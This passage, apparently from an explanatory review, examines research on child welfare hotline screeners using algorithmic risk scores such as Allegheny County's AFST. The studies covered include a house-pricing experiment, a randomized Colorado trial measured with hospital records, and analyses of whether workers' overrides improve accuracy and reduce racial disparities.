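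Training also doesn't change what the AFST predicts. All five workers the researchers asked agreed that it predicted a different kind of risk from the one they assessed. Practice can teach workers to recognise this difference but can't remove it. According to the interview study, a better interface may not bring out the full value of combining human and AI judgment until someone deals with that mismatch. The same limit applies to training. In the workshop paper, Kawakami and colleagues had already said they expected to find a need for "fundamentally different kinds" of decision tools. One possibility from the interviews was a tool that would combine the county's records with what the screener had learned about the family and pass that joint assessment to the supervisor.

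## Do people decide better when they use knowledge the model lacks?

Teaching screeners to weigh a score against their own knowledge is worthwhile only if that knowledge improves their decisions. Researchers can test this with three comparisons that are easy to confuse. They test whether access to a score helps by comparing workers who can see it with workers who can't. They test whether workers' overrides help by comparing the workers' decisions with what would have happened if everyone had followed the score. To test whether training improves the overrides, they would have to train some workers and not others, and show both groups the score. A score could help even if most overrides were mistakes, and overrides could help without any training.

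### Pricing houses with three facts the model lacked

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) asked 664 adults in the United States to estimate what houses had sold for, a task with a known answer. Each participant saw eight facts about a house and the price predicted by a model that had only five of them. The model lacked the rating of the house's materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. Adding these three facts would have raised its accuracy from about 70% to about 81%, so participants had useful information that the model lacked.

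Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each estimate, and then priced another 12 without feedback. The researchers picked houses so that lacking the three hidden facts made the model's price too high in half the cases and too low in the other half, which meant nobody could do well by always guessing higher than the model. One randomly chosen group received no prompts, another learned at the start which facts the model lacked, and a third got the same notice plus a reminder with every house.

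On average, participants' estimates were $17,841 closer to the true price than the model's, so their adjustments helped. The experiment can't show whether seeing the model's price helped, because everyone saw it.

The prompts had much less effect. Participants beat the model by $17,466 without prompts, $15,560 with the initial notice and $20,226 with constant reminders. Neither prompted group was significantly more accurate than the unprompted one. But the reminders changed how people made their estimates. The 172 experienced participants, who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale, often distrusted the model, and one wrote that its predictions "did not help my own predictions at all". With constant reminders, experienced participants' estimates looked much more like a combination of the model's price and the three hidden facts.

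The 492 less experienced participants gave more weight to the materials rating when they had constant reminders. Those who saw only the initial notice made slightly larger errors than similar people who had no prompts. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the notice made them doubt the model without showing them how to correct it. Trainers could do the same harm if they tell novices about a tool's blind spots without teaching them how to adjust for them.

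The prompts may have been unnecessary because feedback had already taught people what mattered. Even without prompts, participants learned to use the bathrooms and the materials rating, which were easy to find among eight facts. Screeners have hundreds of pieces of data and seldom get quick feedback, so prompts might help them more. De-Arteaga and Holstein tested the idea again in 2024 in two online experiments. According to CASMI's *Outcomes*, a list of publications from a research centre at Northwestern University, the prompts could again change how people combined information but did not always improve performance.

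A fact the model lacks may add little to its prediction, so people practising critical use can adjust too much for it. The type of heating predicted prices well by itself, but giving it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point because the other facts already conveyed most of the same information. Someone who adjusted heavily for heating would have counted that information twice. Participants avoided this mistake, perhaps because ten of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, but a screener might make it. If a caller says that a mother uses drugs, the screener may treat this as new information and raise the estimate of risk, although the mother's treatment records have already raised the score.

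### What happened when the displayed score was wrong

The software fault in Allegheny County let researchers study overrides at a working hotline. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 referrals, using records from January 2015 to December 2017. They compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the AFST should have displayed.

After the tool was introduced, staff still investigated about 45% of referrals, but they investigated more of the high-scoring ones. Among referrals whose correct placement score was 18 or higher, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Part of this increase may come from the mandatory screen-in rule.

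Staff investigated only 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory screen-ins, and 57% of those that the fault had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Cheng and Chouldechova later found the same imbalance in data from a longer period.

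De-Arteaga and colleagues also followed families past the screening decision. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, caseworkers opened a case for services in more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. Caseworkers do not see the score, so their decisions are partly independent evidence that the screeners had found families who needed help. However, caseworkers belong to the same agency as the screeners and may be influenced by the same family history. There is no similar check for families whose reports the screeners closed.

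These results support letting workers override a faulty tool. They are weaker evidence for critical use, because the data don't show whether workers based an override on records the tool should have used or on something the caller said.

### Racial disparities with and without the workers

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' decisions in Allegheny County with those the AFST would have made alone, using referrals from August 2016 to July 2018. If the tool had made the decisions, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making them, the gap was 9 points. In interviews held to help explain the results, workers said they considered the whole referral and made allowances for the tool's limitations.

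This is evidence that overrides reduced a disparity, but not that they improved decisions. A hotline that chose families by lottery would have almost no racial gap but would protect children badly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a gap could be justified if one group of children faced greater danger. They also found that the AFST predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did, though they argue, based on interviews, that workers had a different goal. We therefore can't tell from their study whether the smaller gap left any child less safe.

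The county said in a response to the critic Virginia Eubanks that it never lets the tool make the decision. The interviews support this, since workers were not following the score blindly. The county has disavowed the automated policy in the comparison, but Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform fear that an agency might someday adopt it to save money.

The county commissioned Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince to study the effect of introducing the tool, and they used the same two years of data. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, accuracy rose for children whom staff investigated and may have fallen slightly for those they screened out. The racial gap in investigation rates shrank, but the racial gap in accuracy may have widened.

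Overrides can also widen racial disparities. Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, which both Allegheny studies cite, found that judges increased the gap between Black and white defendants when they departed from a risk tool's recommendations. People with discretion can act on their prejudices as well as on facts the model lacks.

### A randomized trial with hospital records

The best evidence on whether access to a score helps comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Each household was randomly assigned to have its score available or hidden, and stayed in the same group if it was reported again. About 170 workers took part, deciding in teams of around five. The score predicted removal from home, as the AFST's does, but did not consider the current allegation.

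Teams could ignore the score, but they recorded looking at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. They heard the full account of the call before seeing the score, then discussed the case until they agreed.

The main outcomes came from statewide hospital records, which neither the model nor the workers had. In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if access to the score had no effect.

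| Hospital visits per child | Average without the score | Change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

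All six outcomes improved, though none of the changes was statistically significant on its own at the usual 0.05 level. Grimon and Mills combined the outcomes into a harm index that weights them equally, and access to the score lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six outcomes before the trial but not the method of combining them, and the result depends somewhat on the method. When they counted each relevant hospital visit once, the drop was 13% (p = 0.100). This is good evidence of a benefit, but it isn't conclusive. They detected no effect on removals or repeat referrals, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

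Workers achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. The chance of an investigation hardly rose with the score, with or without access. With access, they chose different children to investigate among those with similar scores.

Grimon and Mills compared screened-out children in the group with scores to those in the group without. Random assignment made the two groups of households alike at the start, and the agency had not investigated any of these children. If the screened-out children in the group with scores came to less harm, the teams in that group had probably done better at identifying who was safe. These children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower, though the estimate is imprecise. When the agency did investigate, it found injuries in about 11% of children in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the other group.

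The teams' notes suggest how a score could improve decisions that don't follow it. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words that distinguished new events from old ones. The benefit was concentrated in harder cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think workers could focus more on the current allegation because the score had already summed up the family's history. If so, the workers were roughly practicing critical use, since they compared a summary of the past with information the model lacked. The notes are only indirect evidence of this, because a team can mention custody without reasoning well about it.

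The claims about fairness have become weaker between drafts. An earlier version reported a highly significant reduction in disparities in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but that result came from misusing a statistical command. In the February 2026 version, the estimated reductions are still large, at 50 to 80%, but can't be distinguished from zero. This version also excludes 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool. Including them had made access to the tool appear to weaken the link between scores and investigations.

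Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the scores investigated Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children. Teams with access investigated both groups at similar rates. The racial findings are based on only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

### Would following the score have been better?

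The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated what might have happened in such a group by ranking the children assigned to have no score available and supposing that the agency investigated the top 30%, the same share that workers investigated.

For many children, the workers' decision matched the one this rule would have produced, so the outcome was already known. Where workers had investigated but the rule would not have called for it, the researchers assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. Where the rule would have called for an investigation that workers had not done, the researchers tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps.

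Even with these generous assumptions, the algorithm alone did no better than workers with access to the score, unless investigations had implausibly large benefits. The workers' results were slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore stronger than the evidence on child harm, which suggests only that automation would probably not have been an improvement. The case against automation is somewhat stronger on fairness, because Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated considerably more often under the rule than they were by workers, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

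A second calculation concerns overrides of very high scores, which worry agencies most. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports workers closed without seeing the score, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When workers could see the score and still closed the report, later harm was about 0.1 standard deviations above average. A rule requiring investigation of every child who scored 20 might have prevented considerable harm before the tool was introduced, but much less once workers could see the score. This is the closest the trial comes to showing that informed overrides were sound, though the group is small and the estimate is again imprecise (p = 0.070).

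### Why other counties saw smaller effects

In the transcript study mentioned earlier, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman examined 207 referrals from 41 recorded team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, and found only two decisions that workers changed in response to a high score. Teams had access to the tool for only some of these referrals, but two is still very few. If scores influence decisions so little, it is hard to see how they could have reduced injuries elsewhere.

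The results may depend partly on what each study could observe. A transcript shows a change of mind only if a team leans one way and later says something different. In the hospital-records trial, teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could have affected what they discussed without anyone reversing a decision. The larger randomized trial in Douglas County can't settle the question. According to Grimon and Mills, it was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes, partly because of the pandemic, and a new report could move a family to a different group.

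Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation meant that teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They used about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023 and compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived. (Vaithianathan led the development of both the AFST and the tool in the hospital-records trial.)

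With access to the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and put some of the families they did investigate on a less intrusive track. The effects were small, did not extend to higher-risk families and faded over time. Haim and Vaithianathan attribute this to office routines and workers' discretion. They also point out that the score omits the facts of the current report, so it does not match the legal standard for an investigation. Teams that agree more closely with the score therefore do not necessarily make better decisions.

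Allegheny County's decisions moved towards the score after the tool arrived, and the office pressured staff to follow the highest scores. In the hospital-records trial, where use was voluntary, decisions did not move towards the score, yet children had fewer injuries. A researcher who had measured only agreement with the score would have concluded that the tool had failed there. In the county with morning and afternoon meetings, the reported effects are on decisions, so they don't show whether the small changes made children safer.

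The fading is a more serious discrepancy. The hospital-records trial lasted only 17 months and found no benefit for the last quarter of children to enter. Grimon and Mills suggest that too little time was left to observe these children's hospital visits. That is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if workers had gradually stopped paying attention to the score.

### Whether training improves the overrides

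None of these field studies compared trained workers with untrained ones. The house-price experiment comes closest because it varied what people were told about the model, but its prompts did not clearly improve accuracy. The 2023 experiment with novices tested training in child welfare, but it measured whether their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers, so it doesn't show whether their decisions improved.

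The hospital-records trial included some of the training that critical use calls for. Before the trial, workers studied examples of why they should not decide from the score alone. The law requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history may score very high, but workers should not investigate if the new allegation would not legally count as abuse or neglect. Workers also knew what information went into the model, unlike many of the Allegheny County screeners Kawakami and colleagues observed. This preparation may be one reason the score helped, but the same workers handled families with and without scores, so the trial can't show how much the preparation contributed.
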